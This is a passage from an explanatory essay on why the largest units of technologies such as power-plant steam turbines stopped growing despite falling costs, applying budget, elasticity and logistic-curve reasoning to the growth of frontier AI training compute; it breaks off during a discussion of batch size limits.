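# When Cheaper Technology Stopped Producing Bigger Flagships: Historical Precedents and Frontier AI Training

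## How falling costs enlarge the biggest projects, and what counts as a stop

The largest examples of a technology usually grow as the technology gets cheaper. The biggest steam turbines in power stations had a capacity of 5 to 10 megawatts (MW) in 1910 and more than 1,200 MW by 1980. Boeing's 707, certified in 1958, carried 110 to 140 passengers about 6,700 km, and the 747-300 of 1983 carried at least four times as many nearly twice as far. In several industries this growth has stopped, sometimes while costs were still falling. Utilities stopped ordering larger turbines, airliners stopped getting faster, and households came to want little more light even as it kept getting cheaper.

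Artificial intelligence (AI) has not had such a stop. The computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. Epoch expects the trends behind this growth to continue through 2030. Whether they do depends partly on which causes of the earlier stops have counterparts in AI.

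### Size, performance and total use

A flagship is the largest or highest-performing example of a technology in use at a given time. "Growth" can mean that the largest single machine gets bigger, that the best machine performs better (flies faster, say), or that people use more of the technology in total. One kind of growth often continues after another stops. Airliners kept getting bigger for decades after they had stopped getting faster. The largest coal-fired units had more or less stopped growing by the late 1970s, but total coal capacity kept rising because utilities kept adding units.

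The choice of unit also matters. Wilson (2009), in *Meta-analysis of unit and industry level scaling dynamics in energy technologies*, distinguishes between the wind turbine, which had grown from kilowatts to 3–5 MW over some thirty years, the wind farm, which had reached many hundreds of MW, and the wind industry as a whole. Unit size here means the capacity of one indivisible machine, such as a turbine, an aircraft or a chip. The scale frontier is the largest unit size reached so far, traced over time.

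Developers produce an AI model in a training run, one continuous computation in which software adjusts the model's internal numbers, step by step, to fit a large body of data. The size of a run is its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3×10²³ FLOP in 2020. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Price-performance is the computing power a dollar of hardware buys. A large run uses many thousands of chips at once, so it can grow without any one chip getting bigger, much as a wind farm can grow without bigger turbines.

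In AI too, a smaller training run can produce a better model. OpenAI trained GPT-5, which set a new state of the art in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI explains. The company had concentrated on post-training, in which developers refine a model after it has learned from its main body of data, and doing this to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too many chips. Epoch guessed that later GPT models would return to larger runs. A single smaller run of this kind is therefore poor evidence of a stop.

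### Budget, price and elasticity

The size of a flagship equals the money spent on it divided by the price of a unit of size:

size = budget ÷ price

This is true by definition and useful mainly for bookkeeping. Growth factors multiply, so if the budget doubles while the price halves, the flagship becomes four times as large. If the budget stays level while the price halves, the flagship still doubles in size. A budget that can grow no further therefore cannot by itself stop the flagship from growing while the price falls. It only slows that growth to the rate at which the price falls. The flagship stays the same size only if spending on it falls in proportion to the price.

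A buyer may spend less on the biggest project even as the technology gets cheaper because they already have enough, have nowhere to put a larger one, or face a law against it. The next step up in size may also cost far more per unit than the last one did, even while the standard product gets cheaper. The identity shows where to look for the cause, but not which of these applies.

Budgets also respond to prices, and economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage change in the quantity demanded for a one per cent change in price. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the usual definition for a price P and a quantity Q:

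ε = −(P/Q) × (dQ/dP)

The minus sign makes ε positive for goods that people buy more of when the price falls. Demand is elastic if ε is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

Now suppose that an efficiency gain lets each unit of a resource (a tonne of coal, a kilowatt-hour, an hour of chip time) yield e times as much of the service that people want. The service then costs 1/e as much as before. With a constant elasticity, people use e^ε times as much of it. Each unit of service needs only 1/e of the resource, so total resource use changes by the factor

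e^ε ÷ e = e^(ε−1)

If efficiency doubles (e = 2) and ε = 1.7, people use 3.2 times as much of the service, and resource use rises by about 62%. At ε = 1, they use twice as much, and resource use does not change. At ε = 0.5, they use 41% more, and resource use falls by about 29%. The footprint, meaning the power, chips, land and money that the technology takes up, grows only if ε exceeds 1. Use of the service grows in all three cases, so the footprint can shrink even while demand grows.

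The extra use is called the rebound. At ε = 0.5, it cancels about two fifths of the 50% saving that an engineer would have forecast by assuming unchanged habits. Above ε = 1, the rebound exceeds the forecast saving, so total use rises, which economists call backfire or Jevons' paradox. William Stanley Jevons described it in the 1860s, when Britain's coal consumption rose as its steam engines became more efficient.

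Constant elasticity is a convenient assumption, however, and real demand need not follow it. Hull and Sattath work through an example with a straight-line demand curve, Q = 1 + 3(1 − P), where price and quantity both start at 1. The elasticity is 3 at the starting price, 1 when the price has fallen to two thirds of that level, and one third when it has fallen to one third. Even at a price of zero, buyers would want only four times the original quantity. The same buyers can therefore increase their spending rapidly after early price cuts and reduce it after later ones, without any change in their tastes. This is saturation, where further cost reductions bring little or no growth, and household lighting is the usual example. An elasticity measured during a boom is therefore a poor predictor of later demand.

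There is little evidence on elasticity for computing. Hull and Sattath list three estimates, all for rented cloud machines: 1.2 for Amazon's early service in 2013, between 0.63 and 0.94 on average across groups of virtual machines in a recent study, and about 0.5 in another. They know of none for matrix multiplication, the operation that makes up most of the work in AI. The estimates fall on both sides of 1, and they describe large numbers of customers doing ordinary computing. A handful of laboratories deciding how large a model to train may respond quite differently. In contrast to the low estimates, *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) argues that demand from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, has no natural saturation point as long as more computing gives better results, a condition that still needs evidence.

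### How much of AI's growth comes from spending

Epoch's growth rates supply the AI values for the budget-price identity, though they do not all cover the same years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× (90% interval 4–6×) | since 2020 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | none stated |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× (90% interval 1.36–1.66×) | 2023 to 2025 |
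| Training cost, longer series | 2.4× | since 2016 |

Growth in cost times growth in price-performance should equal growth in compute, and 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2, close to 5. Because the factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. The logarithm of 3.5 is 76% of the logarithm of 5.2, so rising spending accounts for roughly three quarters of the growth and cheaper computing for the other quarter.

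If budgets had stayed flat, training compute would have grown by about 1.5× a year, doubling every 1.7 years instead of about every five months. Over five years, it would have grown sevenfold instead of about 3,000-fold.

The split between spending and computing per dollar mixes periods, but a direct comparison of two models gives a similar result. Epoch AI puts the training cost of GPT-3 at about $2 million and that of Grok 4 at about $500 million, both in 2023 dollars. Between the two, compute rose about 1,600-fold and cost rose 250-fold, so spending again accounts for three quarters of the growth, and computing per dollar improved about 1.44× a year. The agreement is reassuring, although the dollar figures are heavily rounded and two models are not a trend. The longer cost series gives a lower share. Its growth of 2.4× a year, set against the 4.2× that Epoch AI finds for training compute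 since 2018, would put spending's share at about three fifths. It is therefore safe to say that spending accounts for most of the growth, and three quarters is a fair estimate for recent years.

In another breakdown of the 2018 series, chips became 1.41× faster each year, developers used 1.69× as many of them, and runs lasted 1.53× as long. Using more chips and using them for longer both cost money, and together they account for about 73% of the growth. Faster chips don't make computing cheaper by the same factor, because they also cost more. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the company's P100 did in 2016 and delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

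Epoch bases the 1.49× figure on the total peak performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter, divided by what buyers paid for them in constant dollars. This ratio rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Under a flat budget, training runs would therefore grow in jumps, with pauses that an observer could easily mistake for a stop. The measure also leaves out servers, networks and electricity, and chips make up only about half of training cost. If the other items get cheaper more slowly than chips, a flat budget would buy less growth than 1.5× a year.

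Computing budgets were growing quickly in late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list of the institute's findings, reports that compute spending was growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. These figures cover all of the companies' computing, including serving customers, so they indicate the capacity to pay for larger training runs rather than the size of those runs. Epoch's data on chip sales suggest a more distant limit, since the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5× a year since 2024. Unless training runs also keep getting longer, a flagship whose compute grows 5× a year needs twice as large a share of the new chips each year, which cannot continue indefinitely.

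### What growth curves can and cannot reveal

Historical data on how machines stop getting bigger are patchy, and Wilson's study remains one of the few to treat many technologies the same way. Wilson did the work at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) and published a version in *Energy Policy* in 2012. The study compares oil refineries, power plants (coal, gas, nuclear and wind), passenger jets, cars and compact fluorescent light bulbs, converting their capacities to megawatts. It tracks the size of single units separately from the growth of whole industries.

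To each series Wilson fitted a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of growth that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

y = K ÷ (1 + exp(−b(t − t₀)))

Here y is the size at time t, K is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint, and b sets the steepness. At the midpoint, y is half of K and grows fastest. Wilson expresses the steepness as Δt, the time y takes to grow from 10% to 90% of K. Over that time the exponential term falls from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, so Δt = ln 81 ÷ b, or about 4.4/b.

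For the largest units in each technology's first market, Δt was 11 years for nuclear plants, 19 for jets and 41 for gas-fired plants. Average units grew more slowly, with a Δt of 18, 38 and 64 years respectively. Wilson attributes the differences between technologies to the opposing effects of economies of unit scale (the fall in cost per unit of capacity from building a bigger machine) and variety among customers. A nuclear plant has large permit, management and waste costs whatever its size, so builders moved quickly to big units. Gas-fired units sold in sizes from kilowatts to a gigawatt, so their builders had less reason to scale up quickly.

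In most of these industries, builders first put up many small units, then made the units larger over a fairly short period, and then went back to adding more of them. Wilson (2012), in *Up-scaling, formative phases, and learning in the historical diffusion of energy technologies*, reports that an industry's fastest growth can come up to 20 years after the growth in unit size. Li (2008), in *Size matters*, found a similar order in American electricity generation, where the largest generators came within 10% of their ceiling before total capacity levelled off. Both studies describe growth curves without testing causes, and the industries they cover overlap. Still, they suggest that a technology can keep growing after its flagship stops getting bigger.

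It would be valuable to read a ceiling off the curve in advance. This cannot be done reliably before growth has passed its midpoint, and the reason is in the mathematics. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) writes logistic growth as exponential growth minus a limiting term:

dy/dt = ky − ky²/K

The limiting term lowers the growth rate by 1% when y is a hundredth of the ceiling, by 10% when y is a tenth of it, and by half at the midpoint. Early on, ordinary measurement error hides the effect. The early part of the curve is also very nearly K × exp(b(t − t₀)), so doubling K and moving the midpoint later by ln 2 ÷ b leaves it practically unchanged. That shift is 1.7 years for nuclear units, so someone fitting their curve in its early years could not have told a given ceiling from one twice as high with a later midpoint.

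Wilson therefore accepted a curve for a whole industry only if the data had reached at least 60% of the fitted ceiling. Simulations by Debecker and Modis (1994), which Wilson cites, suggest that at that point the ceiling is known to within about 8% if measurement errors are 5%. The uncertainty grows rapidly for series that have not reached the midpoint.

AI offers a recent example of this difficulty, though it concerns performance rather than the size of training runs. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time, and it found that this length had grown exponentially since 2019. METR had also tried a logistic curve, which put the midpoint far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and got a midpoint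 of 6 June 2025, which had already passed. METR measured error on the logarithm of task length, while Ge and colleagues measured it on task length itself, which gives the newest models far more weight. Ge and colleagues say that the data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they present theirs as a plausible alternative, not a forecast. A different measure, Epoch's index of model capabilities, has since shown no levelling-off. From the first reasoning models in September 2024 to November 2026, its frontier rose in a straight line, by 14 points a year.

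K is the ceiling under one period's uses, rules and competitors, so growth can later pass even a well-fitted K. American electrification levelled off before the Second World War, once electricity had replaced watermills and gaslight, then grew again as people bought televisions and air conditioners. Gas-fired power reached a plateau in the late 1970s, when American regulations prohibited burning gas for electricity and other rich countries thought the fuel scarce. A decade later, utilities across those countries were building gas plants in large numbers. For nuclear power in the developed countries, Wilson's curve accounts for over 99% of the variation in total capacity, and the data reach 98% of the ceiling. Wilson still describes the curve as entirely consistent with a second phase of growth if policy on carbon emissions were to favour one.

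### Did costs keep falling?

In every case, the test is whether costs kept falling after the flagship stopped growing. If they did, cheaper technology had stopped producing bigger flagships, and something other than cost must explain why. If costs stopped falling at about the same time, no special explanation is needed, because a constant budget at a constant price buys a flagship of constant size.

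For AI, the two would look very different from outside. Suppose training runs stopped growing at the size of Grok 4's while computing per dollar kept improving by 1.49× a year. A run that cost $500 million would cost about $70 million five years later, and many more organisations could afford one. If chips had also stopped getting cheaper, only the organisations that could already afford the largest runs would be able to do them.

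The test is not always simple to apply. Where building a bigger machine was itself a source of savings, an end to growth in size can end the decline in costs, so the order of events matters. Wilson's 2012 article warns that experience curves, which plot cost against an industry's cumulative output, tend to mix up what manufacturers learned with what they gained from larger units. This problem is acute for power-plant turbines. Timing is another difficulty, because a plateau of several years can turn out to have been a pause, as it did with the gas plants of the 1970s.

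The precedents are also a biased sample. Turbines, airliners and household lamps come up in discussions of this kind because they stopped, so the number of such cases is not evidence of how likely a stop is in AI. They can still be used to identify mechanisms and, to some extent, the conditions under which each one took hold. Wilson's sample has a similar bias, because the method required growth that had visibly slowed. It excluded solar panels, mobile phones, and wind power everywhere except Denmark, mostly because they were still growing exponentially. Even in Denmark, where total wind capacity had begun to level off by 2008, turbines were still far from any ceiling in size.

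## Power-plant units: metal, breakdowns and slower demand

Most large coal, oil and nuclear power stations make electricity with steam. In a coal-fired station, burning coal turns water in a boiler into high-pressure steam. The steam spins a turbine, which drives a generator. A condenser then cools the steam back into water, which returns to the boiler. A boiler, turbine and generator together form a unit, which can run independently of any others on the site. A station may hold several units, so a utility can enlarge it by adding units of the same size.

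Most of the growth in turbine size between 1910 and 1980 came after 1950. Borum (1989), in *The Size-Reliability Tradeoff and the Construction Cost of Coal-Burning Generating Units*, reprints figures on new American coal-fired units that the economists Paul Joskow and Nancy Rose compiled:

| Period | New units | Average size (MW) | Largest (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–54 | 99 | 124 | 175 |
| 1955–59 | 175 | 168 | 335 |
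| 1960–64 | 104 | 242 | 704 |
| 1965–69 | 100 | 407 | 950 |
| 1970–74 | 109 | 591 | 1,300 |
| 1975–80 | 127 | 545 | 1,300 |
| 1981–82 | 41 | 517 | 891 |

The list appears to leave out units under 100 MW, so the early averages are too high. *Forward into the Past* (Gordon, 1992), a study of productivity in American steam-electric plants, reports that 58% of new units in 1948 were below 50 MW. The size of the largest unit roughly doubled every five years until the early 1960s, grew more slowly for another decade and then stopped growing.

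Steam turbines of all kinds, including those in nuclear plants, followed a similar course. The largest grew sixfold between 1950 and 1970 but only about 30% afterwards, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The biggest now in service, at the Taishan nuclear station in southern China, are about 1,750 MW each, roughly a third larger than the 1,300 MW coal-fired units that started up at Cumberland, Tennessee, in 1973. Coal-fired units have grown even less. One of the largest, a 1,350 MW unit at Pingshan in eastern China, is only 4% bigger than Cumberland's.

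### Why bigger units cost less

Much of the saving from building larger units comes from geometry. Phung (1987) explains in *Theory and Evidence for Using the Economy-of-Scale Law in Power Plant Economics* that the cost of equipment depends roughly on its surface area, while its capacity depends on its volume. Doubling the volume of a sphere increases its surface area by only 59%. Engineers approximate this relationship with the six-tenths rule, under which capital cost is proportional to capacity raised to the power 0.6. A unit with twice the capacity then costs 1.52 times as much (2^0.6), so each kilowatt of capacity costs 24% less.

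Larger stations also saved labour and fuel. Gordon analysed several thousand annual records from American stations between 1948 and 1987. With other characteristics held constant, a station with twice the capacity used about 6% less fuel per kilowatt-hour, and a coal-fired station with twice the capacity needed only about 50% more staff.

Building a larger power plant saves less on the whole plant than the six-tenths rule implies, because some costs depend little on equipment size. Most engineering studies that Phung reviewed put the exponent for coal-fired plants between 0.7 and 0.9. Most econometric studies, which used the final bills, found little or no saving from size. Phung attributes the difference to regulatory costs and to interest and inflation during construction, all of which the engineering studies left out. Large plants often took longer to build, so these costs could cancel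 the savings from larger equipment.

Joskow and Rose's own econometric estimate falls within the engineers' range. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) describes their simplest model, in which cost per kilowatt varies with unit size to the power −0.183. Total cost therefore rises with size to the power 0.817, and doubling the size saves about 12% per kilowatt. The estimate is not very stable. When Joskow and Rose grouped the units by steam pressure and tried other models, the results ranged from large savings for bigger units to higher costs per kilowatt.

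Phung also warns that a single exponent holds only over a limited range of sizes. If a larger machine strains its materials, the saving can shrink or turn into a loss.

### The efficiency plateau

Until the late 1950s, new units became more efficient as well as larger. Thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's energy that leaves the plant as electricity, rose from below 3% in the earliest coal-fired plants to an average of 22% in 1947 and about 33% by the late 1950s. The American average then stayed there for half a century.

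McNerney and colleagues break the figure down. A typical steam cycle, with steam at 1,000°F (about 540°C), could in theory turn about 46% of the heat into work. In practice, the boiler delivers 87% of the fuel's heat, the turbine produces 92% of the work an ideal one would, and friction, pumps and other auxiliary equipment cause further losses. Together, these losses leave about 70% of the theoretical output, and 70% of 46% is 32%. Most components were already more than 90% efficient, so improving them could not add much.

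The alternative was to raise the theoretical limit with hotter steam at higher pressure. Designers had done this for decades, helped after the war by steel alloys developed for aircraft and artillery. A few plants reached 40% efficiency, but each further gain required more expensive steel. Heat also damaged the metal. According to Gordon, steam temperatures in a typical unit rose by 100 degrees between the 1950s and the 1960s, and corrosion became fifty times as active. Plants had to shut down more often for repairs, which offset some of the fuel savings.

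Average efficiency kept rising in Europe and Japan, so 33% was not a physical limit. McNerney and colleagues think the American figure was probably the best compromise between the price of fuel and the price of a more efficient plant. Still, for manufacturers, efficiency gains had largely run out as a source of savings, and they relied more heavily on size.

### Breakdowns in the largest units

By the end of the 1960s, utilities had found that units above 600 MW could be out of service up to five times as much as units of around 100 MW. According to Gordon, heavier machines take longer to cool before a repair and to heat up afterwards. Larger units are also more complex, with more parts that can fail.

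The turbine blades were a particular problem, and some twisted or cracked. A turbine has to turn at a speed that matches the grid, which is 3,600 or 1,800 revolutions a minute in North America. Passing more steam through it requires longer blades, and at a fixed speed the force on a blade increases with its mass and its distance from the shaft. In large units, this force could reach 33 tons on a 7-pound blade, more than 9,000 times the blade's weight.

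Manufacturers might have caught more of these faults if they had moved more slowly. Before the war they practised what Gordon calls "design-by-experience", in which engineers ran each new size for a while and corrected its faults before designing the next. Under pressure from fast-growing demand, they switched to "design-by-extrapolation" and planned the next size before the last had an operating record. The largest new coal-fired unit went from 335 MW in the late 1950s to 704 MW in the early 1960s. Large units take years to design and build, so the designers of the 704 MW unit could have had little experience of running units even half that size. As early as 1955, an engineer objected that "size has now outrun progress" in metallurgy.

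Gordon telephoned 24 plant managers about such problems, half of them in 1982 and half in 1990. At the Sammis station in Ohio, which had installed its last unit in 1971, serious maintenance trouble began around 1978, and staff rose from 450 to 860 with no increase in capacity. A manager at Homer City in Pennsylvania said that manufacturers had extrapolated from smaller units and assured buyers that the larger ones would need no extra maintenance. For a later unit, the company specified slower-moving gas and boiler tubes that were a third thicker. The managers disagreed about the best size. One favoured 600–650 MW, and another thought 1,000–1,100 MW was the most a utility could manage.

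These interviews add detail but are not a representative sample. In 1982, Gordon called only stations with many more employees than the statistical model predicted, which would tend to be the ones with the worst maintenance problems.

The industry also retreated from its most advanced boilers. These "supercritical" boilers operate above 3,206 pounds per square inch, where water heated to 706°F turns directly into dry steam without first forming a mixture of steam and boiling water. They need less equipment for handling wet steam but stronger materials. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Rose and Joskow, 1988) explains that utilities first used the technology in 1957 and that it was a more radical change than earlier increases in pressure. The promised improvement in efficiency was only about 2–5%.

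Supercritical boilers accounted for 63% of new capacity in 1970–74, about 31% in 1975–80 and only 6% in 1981–82. Plant managers complained to Gordon of leaks, overheating, complicated valves and constant false alarms. Joskow and Rose (1984), in *The effects of technological change, experience and environmental regulation*, studied more than 400 units and concluded that utilities had probably abandoned the technology because of poor operation and much lower expectations of demand, not high construction costs. Size may have done more harm than pressure. Gordon notes that, in their data, going from 500 to 900 MW with an ordinary boiler reduced availability more than switching to a supercritical boiler of the same size.

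### Was a 900 MW unit worth building?

The savings from size can be weighed against availability, the share of time a machine is able to run. Gordon quotes Joskow and Rose's averages for 1969–80, which are 82.8% for 100 MW units and 62.6% for 900 MW units. If availability falls in a straight line between these sizes, a 600 MW unit would be available 70.2% of the time, but this estimate is sensitive to the straight-line assumption.

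On average, the 600 MW unit has 421 MW available and the 900 MW unit has 563 MW. The larger unit therefore has 50% more capacity on paper but only 34% more that can be used. Under the six-tenths rule it costs 1.5^0.6, or 1.28, times as much, so each available kilowatt costs about 5% less than in the smaller unit. For any exponent n, the ratio of the two costs is

(cost per available kW at 900 MW) ÷ (cost per available kW at 600 MW) = 1.5^(n−1) × 70.2 ÷ 62.6

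The table gives the larger unit's costs, with those of the 600 MW unit set at 100.

| Exponent n | Cost per installed kW | Cost per available kW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 85 | 95 |
| 0.72 | 89 | 100 |
| 0.817 (Joskow and Rose) | 93 | 104 |
| 0.9 | 96 | 108 |

The larger unit is the worse buy if the exponent is above about 0.72. It is above that in most of the engineering range for coal-fired plants and in Joskow and Rose's simplest model. Whichever unit is the better buy, the difference is only a few per cent. A buyer in the 1960s who trusted the six-tenths rule and expected both units to have equal availability would have forecast a 15% saving from the larger one.

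In other data, availability falls less among the biggest units. Borum gives average availabilities for all American fossil-fuelled steam units from 1971 to 1980, including those burning oil and gas. They fall from 83% at 100–199 MW to 74% at 300–399 MW, but then only to 69.3% at 600–799 MW and 68.5% at 800 MW and above. If availability differed as little between 600 and 900 MW units as between the top two classes, the larger unit would be cheaper at any exponent below about 0.97. The result therefore depends mainly on how much availability drops between 600 and 900 MW, which the published averages do not settle.

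Both versions leave out the cost of reserve power. A utility needs enough spare capacity to cover the sudden loss of its largest unit, so a 900 MW unit can require 300 MW more reserve than a 600 MW one. Large units also make a total outage more likely. At the availabilities in the worked example, and if outages were independent, a utility with two 900 MW units would lose all 1,800 MW 14% of the time, compared with less than 3% of the time for a utility with three 600 MW units. The true figures would be lower because utilities schedule maintenance to avoid such overlaps, but the smaller units would keep their advantage.

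Borum raises a more basic objection to treating availability as a fixed property of each size. A utility can buy a more reliable unit by paying for spare components and better materials. Earlier studies did not account for this, so some large units may have looked cheap per kilowatt because they were poorly made. Borum estimated cost and reliability together for 84 coal-fired units that entered service between 1964 and 1974. Larger units were cheaper per kilowatt than smaller ones when reliability was low, but more expensive when it was high. Capital cost per kilowatt-hour was lowest for units of 300–400 MW that were available 85–90% of the time.

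That optimum is far below what utilities were buying at the time. But it comes from a small sample, drawn from the years when manufacturers were extrapolating most boldly, and later large units might have done better.

### Technology or demand?

Gordon considers two explanations for why units grew larger and then stopped growing. The technological hypothesis is that better metals and designs let units grow until they reached a technical ceiling in the late 1960s. The market hypothesis is that growth depended on rising demand for electricity and ended when higher energy prices in the 1970s slowed that demand. If the market hypothesis is right, units should have started growing again after 1983, when the real price of electricity began to fall.

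Gordon has fairly good evidence that technology was what limited the size of units while they were still growing. New stations built between 1947 and 1950 had two units on average, and six of those in the sample had three or four. If a single larger unit had been available at a lower cost per kilowatt, their owners would presumably have bought it. But this does not establish that technology also ended the growth in 1975.

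Slower demand can limit unit size directly. If demand grows by 6% a year, roughly the rate at which American utilities' output grew from 1953 to 1973, a utility with 10,000 MW of capacity needs another 600 MW each year and can fill a new 1,200 MW unit in two years. If demand grows by 2% a year, filling the unit takes six years. Until then the utility pays interest on equipment it cannot fully use, so it has reason to buy a smaller unit even if the large one is cheaper per kilowatt and never breaks down.

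American demand did slow to about that rate. *Fifteen years later* (Hirsh, 2013), an essay by a historian of the industry, puts growth at around 2% a year from 1973 to 2012. Utilities had just bought a great deal of equipment. Stations in Gordon's sample produced 57% of their maximum possible output in 1969–71 but only 47% in 1975–77, and stayed near that level into the late 1980s.

If breakdowns alone had stopped the largest units from getting bigger, solving them should have let growth resume. Westinghouse, one of the main manufacturers, largely solved them. The forced-outage rate of its units after their first year of service fell from 9% for those shipped in 1965–69 to 2% for those shipped in 1975–80 and 0.5% for those shipped in 1980–84. Yet the largest units did not start growing again, which suggests that weak demand was also limiting their size.

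The test is weakened by the fact that manufacturers were selling smaller units with ordinary boilers by the 1980s, which may explain some of the improvement. The improvement is not evidence that they could have built a reliable 2,000 MW coal-fired unit.

The market hypothesis has not had a fair test either. Gordon favours the technological explanation, partly because of the interviews and partly because units did not grow after electricity prices began to fall in 1983. But utilities had so much idle capacity that they had little reason to buy units of any size. New stations in the sample fell from an average of 11 a year in 1975–77 to two a year in 1986–87. A few years of cheaper electricity was unlikely to revive orders for the largest units under those conditions.

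The most plausible explanation is that breakdowns ended the growth in unit size and slow demand then kept it from resuming. The American figures cannot cleanly separate the two causes, because the first 1,300 MW units and the oil crisis both arrived in 1973.

### Managers and environmental rules

Hirsh calls the halt in progress "technological stasis" and attributes it as much to the behaviour of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers as to the hardware. In an earlier book, from 1989, Hirsh argued that decades of success with one technology had led to the decline. Most managers did not recognise, or did not want to believe, how serious the technical problems were, and concentrated on matters such as finance and public relations.

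The European and Japanese industries did not deteriorate as much as the American one. Their engineers faced the same physics, so the difference must lie partly in how companies designed, ordered and ran their plants. European manufacturers had designed more cautiously. In the United States, two thirds of utility managers in 1964 were trained engineers, and some companies competed to be first with new equipment, but utilities left most of the research to the manufacturers. In 1970, they spent just 0.23% of their revenue on research and development. Westinghouse officials later blamed part of their turbine trouble on having done too little research in the 1960s.

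Gordon takes much of the technical history from Hirsh's 1989 book, so the two are not independent sources. Managers' habits explain the bad units of the 1960s better than they explain what followed, because managers changed course once the faults were obvious. For example, they quickly retreated from supercritical boilers.

Environmental rules came too late to have started the problems, which had appeared in equipment made in the early 1960s. Utilities began responding to the rules in earnest after the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970. The rules then raised both construction costs and staffing. Joskow and Rose estimated that scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust, added about 15% to a plant's construction cost, and cooling towers about 6%. A scrubber at the La Cygne station took 40 to 45 people to operate and maintain, a quarter of the station's workforce. Gordon nevertheless attributes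 less than a third of the unexplained rise in staffing at existing coal-fired stations after 1968 to environmental law.

### Costs, stations and gas turbines

Steam units are an imperfect example of cheaper technology that stopped producing bigger flagships, because their costs stopped falling too. McNerney and colleagues found that the real construction cost per kilowatt of American coal-fired plants fell by about 80% between 1908 and 1970, then doubled by 1987. Coal prices also jumped in the early 1970s. Part of the earlier decline in construction cost came from building larger units, which account for about a third of the fall up to 1970 if Joskow and Rose's size exponent of −0.183 held for the whole period. An end to growth in unit size would therefore have slowed the decline even without the pollution controls, high interest rates and longer construction times that helped to reverse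 it. How much each contributed remains unclear.

Stations continued to grow after units had stopped. The average station in Gordon's sample had a capacity of 681 MW in 1972–74 and 1,195 MW in 1986–87, an increase of 75%. Part of this increase is an artefact, because in 1982 the government publication that supplied the data dropped a quarter of the stations, whose average size in 1981 was only a third of the average for all stations. Removing them would by itself raise the mean by about 22%. After adjusting for this, the average station still grew by roughly 44%, to about 980 MW.

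New stations explain little of that growth in the later 1970s, because they opened at about the average size of those already running. Most of it must have come from extra units at existing stations and from small, old stations dropping out of the sample. The San Juan station in New Mexico, for example, installed four units between 1973 and 1982. Adding a unit of a familiar size let a utility share land, railways and transmission lines between units without the risks of a bigger turbine.

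Further efficiency gains came from a smaller machine, the gas turbine, which burns fuel in compressed air and sends the hot gas straight through its blades, without a boiler. In a combined-cycle plant, the exhaust then makes steam for a second turbine. The gas enters the first turbine much hotter than the steam in a conventional unit, which allows the plant to turn more of the heat into work. The best combined-cycle plants are now more than 60% efficient, so they use about 45% less fuel energy per kilowatt-hour than a steam plant that is 33% efficient. The largest gas turbines have a capacity of about 600 MW, less than half that of a Cumberland unit.

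Many American power stations first installed gas turbines as auxiliary units. Three of the managers Gordon interviewed had them, all installed in 1968 or later, to meet peak demand. A 1978 law gave non-utility companies an incentive to generate power, especially by cogeneration, which produces electricity and useful heat together and often uses gas turbines. Hirsh notes that these companies could often match the utilities' costs. This weakened the argument that only a regulated monopoly with very large plants could supply cheap electricity. By the 1990s, the plant with the largest turbine was no longer the most efficient one a utility could order.

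## Physical and engineering limits on a single AI training run

AI training runs use many chips, usually GPUs (graphics processing units, which do many calculations at once). Developers enlarge a run by adding chips, much as a utility enlarges a power station by adding turbines. The run could still reach a limit because the chips depend on one another, or because developers run short of chips, buildings or electricity.

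In ordinary training, chips work in groups of up to several thousand, and each group holds a complete copy of the model, called a replica. At every step, each replica processes its own share of a batch of text and calculates how the model's internal numbers should change. The replicas then average these changes, apply the result and start the next step together, so one slow or broken chip can hold up all the others.

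### Communication and batch size

Data take longer to travel between distant chips, which complicates the design of a large training run but does not set a maximum size. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta network that joins GPUs in several buildings. The delay between two GPUs is 7 times as long between racks as within one, 15 times as long between zones of a building and 30 times as long between buildings. Chips within a replica have to exchange results many times in each step, so Meta keeps every replica inside one building. Only the replicas' proposed changes to the model travel between buildings, once per step of about 20 seconds.

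Batch size is a tighter restriction. A developer who adds replicas usually gives each step a bigger batch, and averaging over more text makes each change more accurate. Beyond a certain point, however, the change is already accurate enough, and extra text in the same step is mostly wasted. Researchers call this point the critical batch size, B_crit. They measure batches in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Power Lines* (2025) defines B_crit as D_min ÷ S_min, where D_min is the smallest number of tokens that can bring a model to a given level of performance and S_min is the smallest number of steps. In the standard model, a run with batch size B needs

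steps = S_min × (1 + B_crit ÷ B)

tokens = D_min × (1 + B ÷ B_crit)

At the critical batch size, a training run needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of tokens. A batch ten times larger reduces the number of steps by 45% but requires 5.5 times as many tokens, and so about 5.5 times as much computing.

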